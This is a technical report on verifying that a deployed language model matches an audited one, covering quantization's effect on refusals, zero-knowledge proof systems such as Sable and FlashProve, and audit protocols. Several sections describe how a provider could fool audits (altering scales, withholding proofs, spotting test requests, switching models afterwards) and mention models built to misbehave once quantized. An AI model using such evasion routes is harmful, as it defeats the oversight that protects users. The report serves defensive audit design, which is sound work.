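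Even an accurate reading of a model's activations may not predict its behavior. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the space of activations. Kadadekar compared this direction in the original models and their AWQ and GPTQ copies. It was almost unchanged in every copy (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 60 points. Measures of the models' confidence didn't identify the dangerous copies either.

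Kaya measured how far each prompt moved the model along the refusal direction. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved less toward refusal than the original, as one would expect from its behavior. But several other copies showed nearly the same change in activations and still refused as often as before. Fu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between activations and behavior for truthfulness. Quantized models prompted to lie gave false answers, but probes on their activations could still distinguish true statements from false ones.

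*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a protocol for comparing how models internally recognize danger at different precisions, which could in principle show where a circuit function departs from its original. The wording of refusals may be a better warning sign. Kadadekar combined four measures of change in refusals, including their length and the variety of their openings, into a score that flagged all ten worrying copies. But Kadadekar chose the score's weights and cutoffs using the same data, so the score needs testing on other models.

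### From ordinary quantization to circuit functions

No known safety evaluation has been run on a cryptographic circuit function itself, and studies of ordinary quantization are an imperfect substitute. Most of them test models with only the weights rounded, often to 4 bits, and the activations and nonlinear functions left in floating point. Circuit functions usually keep more bits for the weights but also change the activations and nonlinear functions. The results for 4-bit copies could therefore overstate or understate how much a circuit changes a model's behavior.

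An 8-bit circuit may not be as harmless as Kaya's 8-bit copies, which changed the log probability of the original's replies by at most 0.002 nats per token. Solberg's 8-bit circuits lose 0.02 to 0.08 nats per token on encyclopedia text, which is closer to the 0.04 to 0.14 that Kaya's standard 4-bit copies lost on the original's replies, although the texts differ. The circuits would not necessarily shift refusals as much as the 4-bit copies did, because the format that lost the most likelihood in Kaya's study left Qwen2.5-3B's behavior almost unchanged in the test with supplied opening words.

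These studies also measured the side effects of compression done in good faith, but published work that Kaya cites shows that developers can build a model to behave differently once it is quantized.

The missing experiment would be easy to do, because the integer function runs on ordinary hardware without any proofs and Solberg has released code for one such function. An auditor would give the integer function and the served model the same harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble them, and open-ended questions, then count how many labels change in each direction. Running the served model on a second type of GPU would show how many labels change through ordinary numerical variation. Kaya used 8-bit copies as a similar baseline. Without them, readers could easily have mistaken the many label changes in the 4-bit copies for an effect of compression on safety.

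## Tying the audited circuit to the model that serves users

Measuring how closely a circuit function matches a served model is of little use if the developer can change either one afterwards. An audit needs evidence for every step from the original weights to the responses users receive. The conversion program first turns the weights into a circuit with its own integers, constants and tables, which the auditor then evaluates. A cryptographic proof covers only that evaluation, not the conversion or the function that answers users, which may differ from the circuit.

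Even the evaluation can mislead if the developer can withhold proofs. Solberg notes that at a positive temperature, a server could refuse requests until the client's random value produces a favorable seed. If a circuit complies with 3% of harmful requests and the auditor tolerates missing proofs for 5%, the developer can hide every failure. The auditor should therefore count a missing proof as a failure.

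### What a commitment to the weights leaves open

In the toy model that scores "refuse" and "comply", the circuit function stores the weights as the integers 5 and 5 for "refuse" and 5 and 4 for "comply". Each integer represents a weight in steps of 5, so the scores are 50 and 45. If the developer changes the step for "comply" from 5 to 6, its score rises to 54 and the model complies. The commitment to the integers stays the same because the integers have not changed.

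A real circuit has many more such constants. In Sable they include every layer's scales and shifts, the tables for the exponential and SiLU, and the biases, which some models learn in training and add to the results of a matrix product. The weight commitment therefore doesn't cover everything those models learned. Solberg's separate digest covers all of these constants, but the verifier must not take the digest from the server, because the server could then choose its own tables. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor recomputes each public table instead of accepting the developer's copy.

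The text around the user's prompt also matters, since a developer could pass a safety test by adding a hidden instruction to refuse. Solberg's verifier converts the prompt to tokens itself and must see the whole sequence, including any system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). If the system prompt is secret, Song proposes a single commitment to it, the deployed weights, their number formats, the tokenizer and the sampling rule.

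### Repeating the conversion of an open model

If the original weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion. Sable's design relies on a public registry of each model's weight commitment and constants digest. An auditor downloads the checkpoint, runs the published conversion program and compares the results with the registry. The program rotates the weights using a matrix generated from a public seed, rounds them, and chooses the remaining scales by running the model on 1,024 tokens of published text. For Qwen2.5-32B this takes under four minutes on one GPU, and two runs gave identical models.

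The program may produce a slightly different model on other hardware, because it uses floating-point matrix products and a rare tie can round the other way. An auditor cannot tell from a digest mismatch whether a harmless tie or tampering caused it. Solberg's main tables avoid this problem because the program recomputes every entry close to a rounding boundary to 60 digits, so all computers get the same table.

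Even for an ordinary compressed model, a developer has to publish a lot of detail before outsiders can repeat the conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a format people often use to run compressed models on their own computers. None of the repositories recorded enough about the software environment to meet the paper's standard for repeating the conversion bit for bit.

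Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce only one. They reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors after working out two missing details: the number format of each weight matrix, and a compiler setting that determines whether a multiplication followed by an addition is rounded once or twice. On Arm processors, they reproduced five.

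Calibration was also hard to reproduce. For one model, Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration statistics from the same text the publisher had used. None of the 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Converting the model with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of its 335 tensors (arrays of weights). A developer therefore has to publish the calibration statistics as well as the text. Sable should be less sensitive, because it rounds its scales to powers of two, and a tiny difference in a measured maximum rarely changes the nearest power.

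An auditor who accepts a near match leaves room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation between computers, and their statistical test missed a targeted change to the token embeddings. Making the conversion reproducible is safer and need not reduce quality. In Liu and Tsai's main comparison, both types of processor produced identical files with one compiler setting, and perplexity rose by 0.06%, which is within the measurement error.

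An exact match shows that the conversion was faithful, but not that the resulting model is safe. If a developer trained the original model to misbehave once its weights are rounded, an auditor who repeats the conversion will get the same misbehaving model.

### Proving the conversion of a closed model

An outsider cannot repeat the conversion if the weights are secret, so the developer would have to commit to both the original file and the integer weights, and prove that the conversion program produces the second from the first.

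Rounding is the easy part to prove. If an original weight w becomes the integer q with step s, the proof must show that

|w − q·s| ≤ s/2

A BF16 weight is an integer times a power of two, so the circuit can check its rounding with integers. For example, the weight 154/512 with a step of 8/512 should become 19, because 19 × 8 = 152 is within half a step (4) of 154. The developer needs to check each weight once per release.

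The proof must also show that the original weights match their published hash. Solberg's circuit for the hash function BLAKE3 takes 2.8 microseconds to prove the constraints for each 64-byte block. At that speed, proving these constraints for a 32-billion-parameter BF16 file would take roughly 50 minutes, which is acceptable for a one-time check but excludes other parts of the proof.

Other steps are harder to prove. Before rounding, Sable's program rotates the weight matrices and merges the normalization weights into them, using floating-point arithmetic. The developer would have to prove those operations with their exact rounding or agree on a tolerance. The scales come from running the model on calibration text, which would also be laborious to prove. If the scales are public, the auditor could accept them without a proof and test the resulting circuit. A developer may also want to hide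 the biases, which would then need their own commitment and proof.

Sable would also need a proof that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, because its security argument depends on this range. For an open model, the auditor can check the range by repeating the conversion. For a closed model, Solberg suggests one proof per release but has not built it.

No known system proves the whole conversion. *zkLLMPoT* hides the weights, but its proof is about an integer copy of them. Song's system avoids the conversion by committing to the weights in the formats the provider deploys, and checks samples of the floating-point computation to within a tolerance.

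Even a complete proof would connect the circuit only to a particular file. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer benchmarked that file or serves it to users.

### Comparing answers on sampled requests

The auditor can also test the connection directly by comparing the served model's answers with the circuit function's on randomly chosen requests. For a closed model, the developer must prove the circuit function's answers, because otherwise the developer could submit the served model's answers for both. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token proof, 3,000 proofs would cost about $190, although a closed model would need a prover that hides the weights.

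If the two functions disagree on a fraction r of all requests, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random requests is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the audited circuit and the served model disagree on 0.1% of requests, the chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 randomly sampled requests is just under 5%. Finding none therefore limits the disagreement rate to about 0.1% with 95% confidence. With one disagreement the limit rises to about 0.16%, and with ten to about 0.57%.

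An auditor can realistically expect no disagreements only if the provider serves the circuit function itself. Otherwise, some labels will differ even if the auditor records only whether each model refused, and the test measures the size of the gap. At the rates Kaya measured for 8-bit copies, 3,000 requests would produce 90 to 300 disagreements. If the provider claims to serve the exact circuit function, a single confirmed disagreement disproves the claim.

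The limit applies only to the kind of requests the auditor sampled. Suppose one user request in 100,000 concerns chemical weapons. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of containing even one, so the two functions could disagree on every such request without the auditor noticing. To get the same 0.1% limit for dangerous requests, the auditor would need to sample 3,000 of them. The limit also doesn't cover what the provider serves after the test.

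The provider must not be able to recognize test requests, since it could then answer them with the circuit function and everyone else with a cheaper model. To prevent this, the provider could commit to a log of all its responses, and the auditor could choose afterwards which ones to check. This may expose users' prompts to the auditor, so either users would have to consent or the auditor would have to send disguised requests through ordinary accounts. Such requests also test the path between the provider and the user, where, as Anthropic points out, a routing service could substitute another model or an attacker could alter the text.

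### When a certified model fails on new data

An audit can also fail when the circuit function and the served model are identical. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified as over 99% accurate on an audit dataset could score below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The provider knew the test data before committing to the model, so it could tailor the model to that data. The proof was still valid because the committed model did reach the certified accuracy on the audit dataset. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published certification systems at least partly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

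One proposed security definition concerns the whole distribution of possible inputs instead of one dataset. A provider should almost always pass if its model has the required property on that distribution, and almost always fail if the model falls clearly short, even if the provider cheats. The provider must also be unable to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor should learn nothing about the model except that it has the property.

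Their protocol meets this definition by fixing the order of events: the provider commits to the model, the auditor draws fresh test data, and the provider then proves the result. To certify an error rate of at most t, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ, where δ allows for sampling error. The true rate is then at most t + 2δ, and the chance of wrongly passing a worse model is at most

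2 exp(−2nδ²)

for n test examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, that chance is below 0.1%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, a model passes with a measured rate of up to 7%, and its true rate is then almost certainly at most 9%. The auditor cannot safely reuse the data once the provider has seen it.

The weakness that Luck and colleagues exploit differs from the fidelity gap because it involves a single function, which behaves differently on two sets of prompts. Fresh test data would not close the fidelity gap, and the test data could still be unrepresentative even if users were served the exact circuit function. An auditor who has dealt with both problems can add the limit on the circuit function's error rate to the limit on how often the served model answers differently. If these limits are 9% and 0.1% on the same distribution of requests, the served model's error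 rate is at most 9.1%.

A developer who sees the test prompts before choosing a conversion could convert the same checkpoint with many scales and tables, then submit the version that refuses most often. *zkLLMPoT* prevents this by fixing the circuit as well as the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts.

### What an audit report should record

Later readers of an audit report should be able to tell exactly which functions the auditor tested and compared. This requires at least the following records:

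| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Original model | Digest of the checkpoint and its number format |
| Conversion | Program version, random seed, calibration results, compiler settings and hardware |
| Circuit | Weight commitment, and a digest of the scales, rounding rules and tables |
| Evaluation | Date of the commitment, how the auditor chose the prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and missing proofs |
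| Served model | Number formats, inference software, GPU types, system prompt, sampling settings and dates of use |
| Comparison | Kinds of requests, number of each kind, and disagreements in each direction |

For a closed model, the developer can publish commitments to secret items, such as the system prompt, and disclose the items themselves only to the auditor.

Ferrara argues that any evaluation used for certification should state the precision and configuration tested, and calls this a small and cheap requirement. Ferrara names the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 among rules that increasingly depend on evaluations, but cites no provision in either that requires developers to record these details. Ferrara does not discuss the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An auditor can make these records a condition of the audit even if the law does not require them.

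## Serving exactly the function that was proven

An auditor does not need to compare the circuit function with the served model if they are the same function. Solberg argues that a proof system needs a precisely defined integer function "and the server must serve that function". The developer fixes every rounding, tie-breaking and sampling decision in advance, then evaluates, proves and serves the resulting function. In the toy example with "refuse" and "comply", the provider would serve the circuit function, which refuses, and drop the coarser version, which complies.

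If a provider served the circuit function that was proven, that function would still differ from the original model, but nobody would be using the original. The difference would be a matter of product quality, and an auditor's findings would apply directly to the model that users talk to.

### Sable's integer function

Between layers, Sable stores each token's vector as 24-bit integers. For Qwen2.5-32B, one unit represents 1/1,024. Before a large matrix product, the function reduces the entries to integers from −127 to 127. It divides the vector by the smallest power of two that makes every entry fit, then rounds to the nearest integer, with ties rounded up. For example, it divides a vector with the entries 1,000, −300 and 37 by 8 and gets 125, −37 and 5. The second entry is a tie, −37.5, which rounds up to −37.

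To normalize the vector, the function sums the squares of these small integers exactly, factors out a power of 4, and looks up the inverse square root of the remaining factor. The RMSNorm weights γ are already part of the next matrix.

The matrix weights are also integers from −127 to 127, with power-of-two scales. If a column holds the weights 20, −50 and 7, its product with the vector above, ignoring normalization, is 2,500 + 1,850 + 35 = 4,385. The terms share one scale, so the function adds them exactly and rounds only once, when it shifts the sum to the output's scale.

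For attention, the function rounds the queries, keys and values to 8 bits with fixed scales and clips anything beyond ±127. It encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, using sines and cosines stored as integers. It then computes the attention scores exactly, subtracts each from the largest, and looks up the exponential in a table whose entries are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. It looks up the reciprocal of the sum of these exponentials in a second table.

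These whole numbers make the softmax coarse. A position whose score is more than about 7.6 nats below the highest gets a weight of exactly 0. Losing one such position hardly matters, but a long prompt can contain thousands. If 10,000 positions scored 8 nats below the highest, the original model would give them about 77% of the attention together, while the integer function would give them none. Solberg found that a floating-point softmax did not improve accuracy, but that test used passages of 2,048 tokens or less, so it is weak evidence about much longer prompts.

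In the feed-forward network, the function looks up SiLU in a table with 32,769 entries. It multiplies the SiLU values by a second set of values, rounds the products to 8 bits, applies the last matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

The final scores are multiples of 1/256. Under greedy decoding, the function picks the token with the highest score, and if several tie, it picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary. At a positive temperature, it turns each score into a whole number of up to 4,096. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with the second and third scoring 1 and 3 nats below the first. The function gives them the numbers 4,096, 1,507 and 204, which add up to 5,807. The seed yields a pseudorandom fraction for each position in the reply. If the fraction is 0.8, the function multiplies it by 5,807 and rounds down to 4,645. The first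 token covers the values from 0 to 4,095 and the second those from 4,096 to 5,602, so the function picks the second.

The proof also covers the end of the reply. The last token must be a stop token unless the reply has reached the agreed maximum length, and no earlier token may be one. Without this rule, a valid reply cut short at any point would also be valid. Some replies in Kaya's tests opened like refusals and then complied, and a server could cut off such a reply before it complied.

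A model generates its reply one token at a time, but the prover can process the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass. The function is deterministic and each position depends only on earlier ones, so the single pass gives exactly the scores that the server computed step by step. Floating-point software often uses different kernels for step-by-step generation and for a single pass, so the scores may differ slightly.

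### Why determinism and range limits are both needed

The function needs a precise definition, and the equations in the proof must be satisfied only by the result it prescribes. The equations can fail to meet this requirement in two ways.

A proof may leave the developer, who acts as the prover, some choice in the computation. Suppose it checked only that the developer had divided the vector 1,000, −300 and 37 by some power of two and rounded correctly. A dishonest developer could divide by 1,024 instead of 8 and get 1, 0 and 0, which erases most of the information. With a choice like this at every layer, the developer could search for a combination that turns a harmful reply into a refusal. Sable therefore requires the prover to identify an entry that would be out of range with the next smaller divisor. Here, 1,000 divided by 4 is 250, which exceeds the limit of 127, so 8 is the smallest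 divisor allowed.

The other failure is wraparound modulo the prime p, which is 2,130,706,433 in Sable. When the circuit normalizes a vector whose sum of squares is small, it first multiplies the sum by a power of two. A dishonest prover could do this to a sum that is not small, for example by multiplying 130,050 by 16,384. The product is p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p. The circuit would then treat the sum of squares as about 2 and return a vector about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this by checking that the sum is below 65,536 before it allows the multiplication. In Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a forgery of this kind, but accepted the same proof once the check was removed from both the prover and the verifier.

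The count of table lookups can also wrap around. The lookup argument counts how often the computation uses each value, modulo p, so a false value used exactly p times would count as unused. A proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable splits them into groups of at most about a billion, which is less than p, and counts each group separately.

### Proving time and serving speed

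On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Solberg's prover took 92.5 seconds to prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Proving four such sequences together took 253 seconds. A single sequence with the same total of 16,384 tokens took longer, 398 seconds, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software. For the 4,096-token sequence, it took about 90 times as long as inference with an FP8 version of the model in SGLang, a common program for serving language models. The proof for that sequence is 135 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or the model's weights.

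A provider would not have to prove every reply. Because the function is deterministic, the provider can store the prompt, the reply and the client's random value, and produce the proof later if an auditor asks. At Solberg's ratio, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 5% to the computation.

However, every reply would have to come from the integer function, so serving speed matters more than proving speed. Solberg compared three versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same GPU, with 4,096-token prompts and 512-token replies. Prefill is the processing of the prompt before the first token of the reply.

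| Version | Decoding, 1 request | Decoding, 32 requests | Prefill, 32 requests | Overall output, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer function | 27.5 tokens/s | 429 tokens/s | 38.8 s | 213 tokens/s |
| FP8 | 25.3 tokens/s | 542 tokens/s | 14.6 s | 366 tokens/s |
| BF16 | 21.0 tokens/s | 270 tokens/s | 23.2 s | 196 tokens/s |

For a single request, the integer function decodes about as fast as FP8, because the main delay is reading the weights from memory and both versions store them in 8 bits. With 32 requests, it decodes at 79% of the FP8 speed and prefill takes 2.7 times as long, so its overall output is 58% of FP8's. It still slightly outperforms BF16, whose larger weights leave room for only about 19 of the 32 requests at a time.

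Part of the difference from FP8 comes from unfinished engineering. Solberg's software processes only two prompts at a time, and its 8-bit matrix products use a routine from an older GPU generation. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B generates only 5 tokens per second for a single request, while the similarly sized dense model reaches 27 despite using ten times as many weights per token. Solberg attributes this to an expert routine that was written for the prover and is inefficient at processing one token at a time.

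Integer serving does not require special hardware. Solberg's attention kernel multiplies small integers on the GPU's floating-point units and adds the products in FP32, which is exact as long as every partial sum stays below 2²⁴.

Making floating-point results reproducible also slows inference, by about 34% in LMSYS's tests. Thinking Machines Lab notes that commercial language models are not deterministic in practice even at temperature zero, so most providers evidently do not accept that slowdown today.

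### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves an integer form of the 4-bit Llama 4 Maverick. Like Sable, it uses tables for the nonlinear steps. Its 64-bit field leaves far more room for large sums than Sable's 31-bit field.

On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Pogorelec reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model in FP8 with vLLM, another common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

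Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Each Sable proof opens a small random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would need nearly five years to prove that many 1,024-token texts.

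FlashProve's proofs cover less of the reply. According to Solberg, a proof normally checks one token, the greedy choice after a given text. An auditor could use one proof to confirm that a reply starts with "Sorry", but would need 300 to check a full 300-token reply. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve does not check sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete.

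The developers proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. However, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and Pogorelec notes that someone has to compare them by hand. The software that produces the protocol's proofs has no formal verification. A bug there could leak the weights, though it could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

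It is unclear whether providers are meant to serve FlashProve's integer function to users. Anthropic describes the goal of such systems as proving that a response came from the committed model, which strictly requires serving the function in the proof. However, the release includes a prover and two verifiers without a serving program, and the developers measured the overhead against a separate FP8 version. The looser standard for stored replies would also work for replies generated by another version. If a provider serves the FP8 version and proves the integer one, the fidelity gap remains.

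Neither system is therefore a complete solution for a provider with a secret model. Sable proves whole replies and comes with serving software, but it exposes the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but proves much less about each reply. Solberg plans to add an outer proof that hides the weights, but has built only its first component.

### Quality, safety tests and updates

A provider that serves the integer model would have to accept some loss of quality, such as the 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points that Sable's integer models lose on a general-knowledge test. Customers may not notice the difference, but competitors would not have to accept it. The strongest argument for serving the integer model is that the loss would be public and measurable, because the provider would publish that model's benchmark scores.

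Serving the integer function also makes earlier safety results less useful. A developer who tested the BF16 model before converting it would need to repeat the tests on the integer model, because the conversion could have changed the model's refusals, as it did in some of Kaya's 4-bit copies. Automated tests are easy to repeat because they need no cryptography. For tests that relied on human experts, the developer could replay the recorded prompts and have the experts review only the replies whose label changed. The developer would still need to do some new testing, since new jailbreaks might work only on the integer model. Converting the model before the main round of safety tests would avoid most of the repetition.

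Testing the integer model, unlike testing the original, could also expose a model that a developer had trained to misbehave only after rounding.

Frequent updates should be manageable, because the cryptographic preparation will usually take less time than the safety tests. Sable's conversion and FlashProve's commitment each take well under an hour. Changing the system prompt requires no new weight commitment, because Sable includes the prompt in the statement being proved.

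Changes to the architecture take more work. To support the Qwen3 models, Solberg had to define integer versions of two more operations, query-key normalization and expert selection, and work out new range limits for each. Small mistakes in these limits are dangerous. If Sable allowed a shift of up to 15 bits instead of 14 for the scores that select the experts, a dishonest prover could forge one of those scores.

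A provider can still speed up a server in many ordinary ways, such as batching requests, storing intermediate results for a shared system prompt, or having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, because an exact function gives the same reply however the server organizes the work. The provider can't use shortcuts that change the result, such as discarding part of the context, unless the developer includes them in the function's definition.

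### Inputs without a defined result

Sable's function is undefined for some inputs. This happens if a value leaves the range of the SiLU table, if a rescaling step needs a larger shift than the circuit supports, or if a result no longer fits in 24 bits after a left shift. The honest prover then stops. Solberg's scan of ordinary and deliberately difficult text found no such input.

The scan of 3,464 sequences of ordinary text is reassuring about ordinary use but too small to rule out rare failures. Even if the sequences were a random sample of user requests, finding no failures would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,100 requests fail. Song sets a target of about one failure in a million responses, including responses to prompts constructed by an attacker. The scan also covered only prompt tokens, not reply tokens.

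For a model with public weights, anyone can check a server's claim that an input is undefined by running the function. If the weights are secret, a provider could make the claim falsely to withhold an embarrassing reply. Honest failures also reveal something about the values inside the model. Song argues that if proofs fail for numerical reasons at any rate above zero, an attacker who sends enough queries can learn from the pattern of failures. A provider that proves one function and serves another has many such failures, one each time the two functions choose different tokens. Serving the integer function leaves only the failures on undefined inputs.

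A developer could also remove the undefined inputs by specifying a result for every case, such as clipping a value that is too large. Solberg did this for the rare tokens on which an earlier version failed. The results might be inaccurate on extreme inputs, but the auditor and the users would get the same ones. Each added rule makes the proof somewhat larger.

### The incentive to serve something else

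In Solberg's test with 32 requests, FP8 produced 72% more output than the integer function on the same GPU, and it is also closer to the original model. A provider that passed an audit with the integer function would have good reason to switch to FP8 afterwards.

A proof covers only the reply it was made for, so the auditor has to keep checking replies after the audit. This is much easier if the provider serves exactly the function that was proven, because a single differing reply then shows that the provider has switched to another function. If the provider serves an approximate copy, the auditor has to accept some differences, and a dishonest provider could hide small changes among them. If the weights are public, users can find a differing reply by running the function themselves on any GPU that supports it, but if the weights are secret, the auditor has to request proofs of sampled replies.

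These checks would not catch a provider that substitutes the FP8 version when it happens to give the same reply as the integer function, because the provider can compute a valid proof afterwards. This does no harm for that reply, since the user received the correct output. A provider could serve FP8 replies only where they match, but it would have to run the integer function to find out, which removes the saving.

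### Training a model for integer arithmetic

Sable's conversion program rounds a finished model without further training. Quantization-aware training could recover some of the lost accuracy by letting the model adapt to the rounding.

During this training, the computer keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the model's output with the rounded value. Suppose a weight is 0.34 and the rounding step is 0.25, so the model uses 0.25. If training raises the precise copy by 0.01 at a time, the model keeps using 0.25 until the copy passes 0.375, then switches to 0.5. The usual training method relies on derivatives, but the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The standard workaround is to round when computing the output but treat the rounding as having a derivative of 1 when computing the updates.

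Training could also improve other parts of the function. A developer could penalize large activations, as Zimerman and colleagues did for polynomial transformers, to keep them within the tables' range. The training program could simulate the 8-bit queries and keys that cause about a third of the perplexity loss in Qwen2.5-32B. It would have to reproduce Sable's rules closely, including the tables and the tie rule, or the model would adapt to errors slightly different from Sable's.

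Only the company can train a closed model, and this kind of training takes far more computation than a four-minute conversion. It also changes the weights, so the trained model could differ from the original in ways unrelated to rounding. That matters little to the auditor if the provider serves the trained model. Solberg names better integer formats as the main open question for Sable's function but did not test this kind of training, so how much of the loss it would recover is unknown.

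### Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

The same idea can work with multiparty computation if the protocol rounds exactly. The developer would run an integer function for users on ordinary hardware, and the developer and the auditor would run the same function jointly on secret inputs. The protocols in *CrypTFlow2* round exactly, but protocols with random truncation do not.

Sable's function would be a poor choice for such a protocol because its exponential table has over 8 million entries. Looking up an entry without revealing which one typically takes work proportional to the table's length. The developer would have to define another function, with smaller tables or with polynomials, and accept its accuracy for all users.

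Multiparty computation also does not prove that the developer used the same weights in the audit as in the public service. The auditor can test this by sending some of the audit prompts to the public service as an ordinary user. If the audit and the service compute exactly the same function and both use greedy decoding, their replies must match.

If a service uses multiparty computation to protect its users' prompts, the model it serves is already the circuit function. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols that use such a service's privacy mechanism to check the computation as well. One of them was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama-2-7B, though its guarantees are weaker.

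With homomorphic encryption, whether a provider can serve exactly the same function in plaintext depends on the scheme. TFHE can evaluate an integer network exactly, apart from a negligible chance of error, so the provider could serve that same network in plaintext. CKKS adds noise, so the encrypted and plaintext versions can only be nearly identical, even if both use the same polynomials. If the noise changes each final score by at most 0.001, the two versions can choose different tokens only where the margin is 0.002 nats or less. In the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, which suggests that roughly 0.02% have one below 0.002. Changing the GPU changes at least ten times as many tokens.

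The larger obstacle for CKKS is that providers would have to serve the polynomial network to everyone. Designs that retrain the model around crude polynomials lose accuracy and gain nothing in ordinary serving, where softmax and GELU take little time. MOAI's close approximations would be easier to accept. They barely changed BERT-base's scores, although Llama-3-8B lost up to 2 percentage points.

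## Proving the floating-point computation itself

A provider that serves a proven integer function has to accept some loss of quality. It could instead keep the original floating-point model and build a circuit that reproduces its arithmetic, including the rounding. The proof would then apply directly to the model users talk to, provided the circuit rounds exactly as the provider's hardware does.

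### One addition and one multiplication

A normalized BF16 number has eight significant bits, counting the leading 1, so a circuit can treat it as an integer from 128 to 255 times a power of two. For example, 201 is 201 × 2⁰ and 75.5 is 151 × 2⁻¹. To add them, the circuit checks four steps:

1. Alignment: the exponents differ by one, so the circuit doubles 201 to get 402. Both numbers now count halves.
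2. Addition: 402 + 151 = 553.
3. Normalization: 553 is too large for eight bits. Dividing by 4 gives 138, remainder 1, in units of 2.
4. Rounding: the remainder is less than half of 4, so 138 stands. The result is 138 × 2 = 276, while the exact sum is 276.5.

The prover supplies the shift, the quotient and the remainder. The circuit checks that 553 = 4 × 138 + 1, that the remainder lies between 0 and 3, and that 138 lies between 128 and 255. Without the last check, a dishonest prover could divide by 16 instead of 4 and get 35 units of 8, or 280.

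Other inputs make the steps harder. Subtracting 200 from 201 leaves 1, which the circuit has to shift up by seven places, so it must be able to find the leading bit anywhere in the result. If the exponents are far apart, most of the smaller number falls below the last place of the larger one. The circuit then keeps a few extra bits and a "sticky" bit, which records whether anything nonzero was lost, to distinguish an exact tie from a value just above it.

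Multiplication needs no alignment. For 201 × 75.5, the circuit multiplies 201 by 151 to get 30,351 and adds the exponents. The product of two such integers always has 15 or 16 bits, so only two shifts are possible. Dividing 30,351 by 128 gives 237 with a remainder of 15, so the result is 237 × 64 = 15,168. The exact product is 15,175.5.

Both operations must also handle special values. An exponent field of all zeros marks zero or a subnormal number, which has no leading 1. A field of all ones marks infinity or "not a number", the required result of 0 × ∞ and ∞ − ∞. A circuit cannot skip the cases that do not apply, so it evaluates all of them and selects the applicable result.

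*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Boolean circuits, which work bit by bit, that need 2,456 gates for a 32-bit addition and 8,854 for a 32-bit multiplication. The 64-bit versions need 15,637 and 44,899 gates, respectively.

### What the cost comparison measures

In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, proving the weight-matrix computations for one token in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B takes an estimated 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with 95.46 seconds with integers. Attention and the nonlinear functions, which the comparison leaves out, would add to the time. Floating-point proving also used 73 to 139 times as much memory as integer proving.

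Only the floating-point figure is an estimate, scaled up from eight output columns per matrix. For a matrix with 5,120 rows, those columns took 19.0 seconds, which Yoon and colleagues multiplied by 640 to cover 5,120 columns. For the matrix with 13,824 rows, eight columns took 42.4 seconds. The larger matrix required 2.7 times as many multiplications but took only 2.2 times as long, so part of the 19 seconds is probably fixed overhead that they also multiplied by 640. If the remaining time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications, the estimate for the block falls to about 26 hours, still nearly 1,000 times the integer figure.

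The two sets of proofs also came from different systems. DeepProve, the integer system, was designed for neural networks, whereas the floating-point circuits come from research on proving a person's location. With eight columns, DeepProve was only 17 to 31 times as fast. Its advantage grows with more columns because its time rose only about elevenfold when the number of columns rose 640-fold. This is probably because a proof system can check an exact matrix product as a whole, while rounding forces it to check each addition.

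In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues wrote two versions of their training-data test that differ only in number format. Both run on SP1, a virtual machine that proves the execution of ordinary programs. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the FP32 version needed 19 times as many processor cycles as the fixed-point one. Proving took 91 seconds for FP32 and 33 for fixed-point, including about 25 seconds of fixed overhead each. The test mostly computes logarithms, so the cycle ratio is weak evidence about matrix products.

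### Double precision with an error check

Riasi and colleagues' system, ZIP, proves inference in double precision, a 64-bit format with 52 mantissa bits. They estimate that a circuit computing GELU step by step in this format needs 6.8 million constraints, the equations that the prover's values must satisfy. ZIP needs about 5,800 constraints for the same function.

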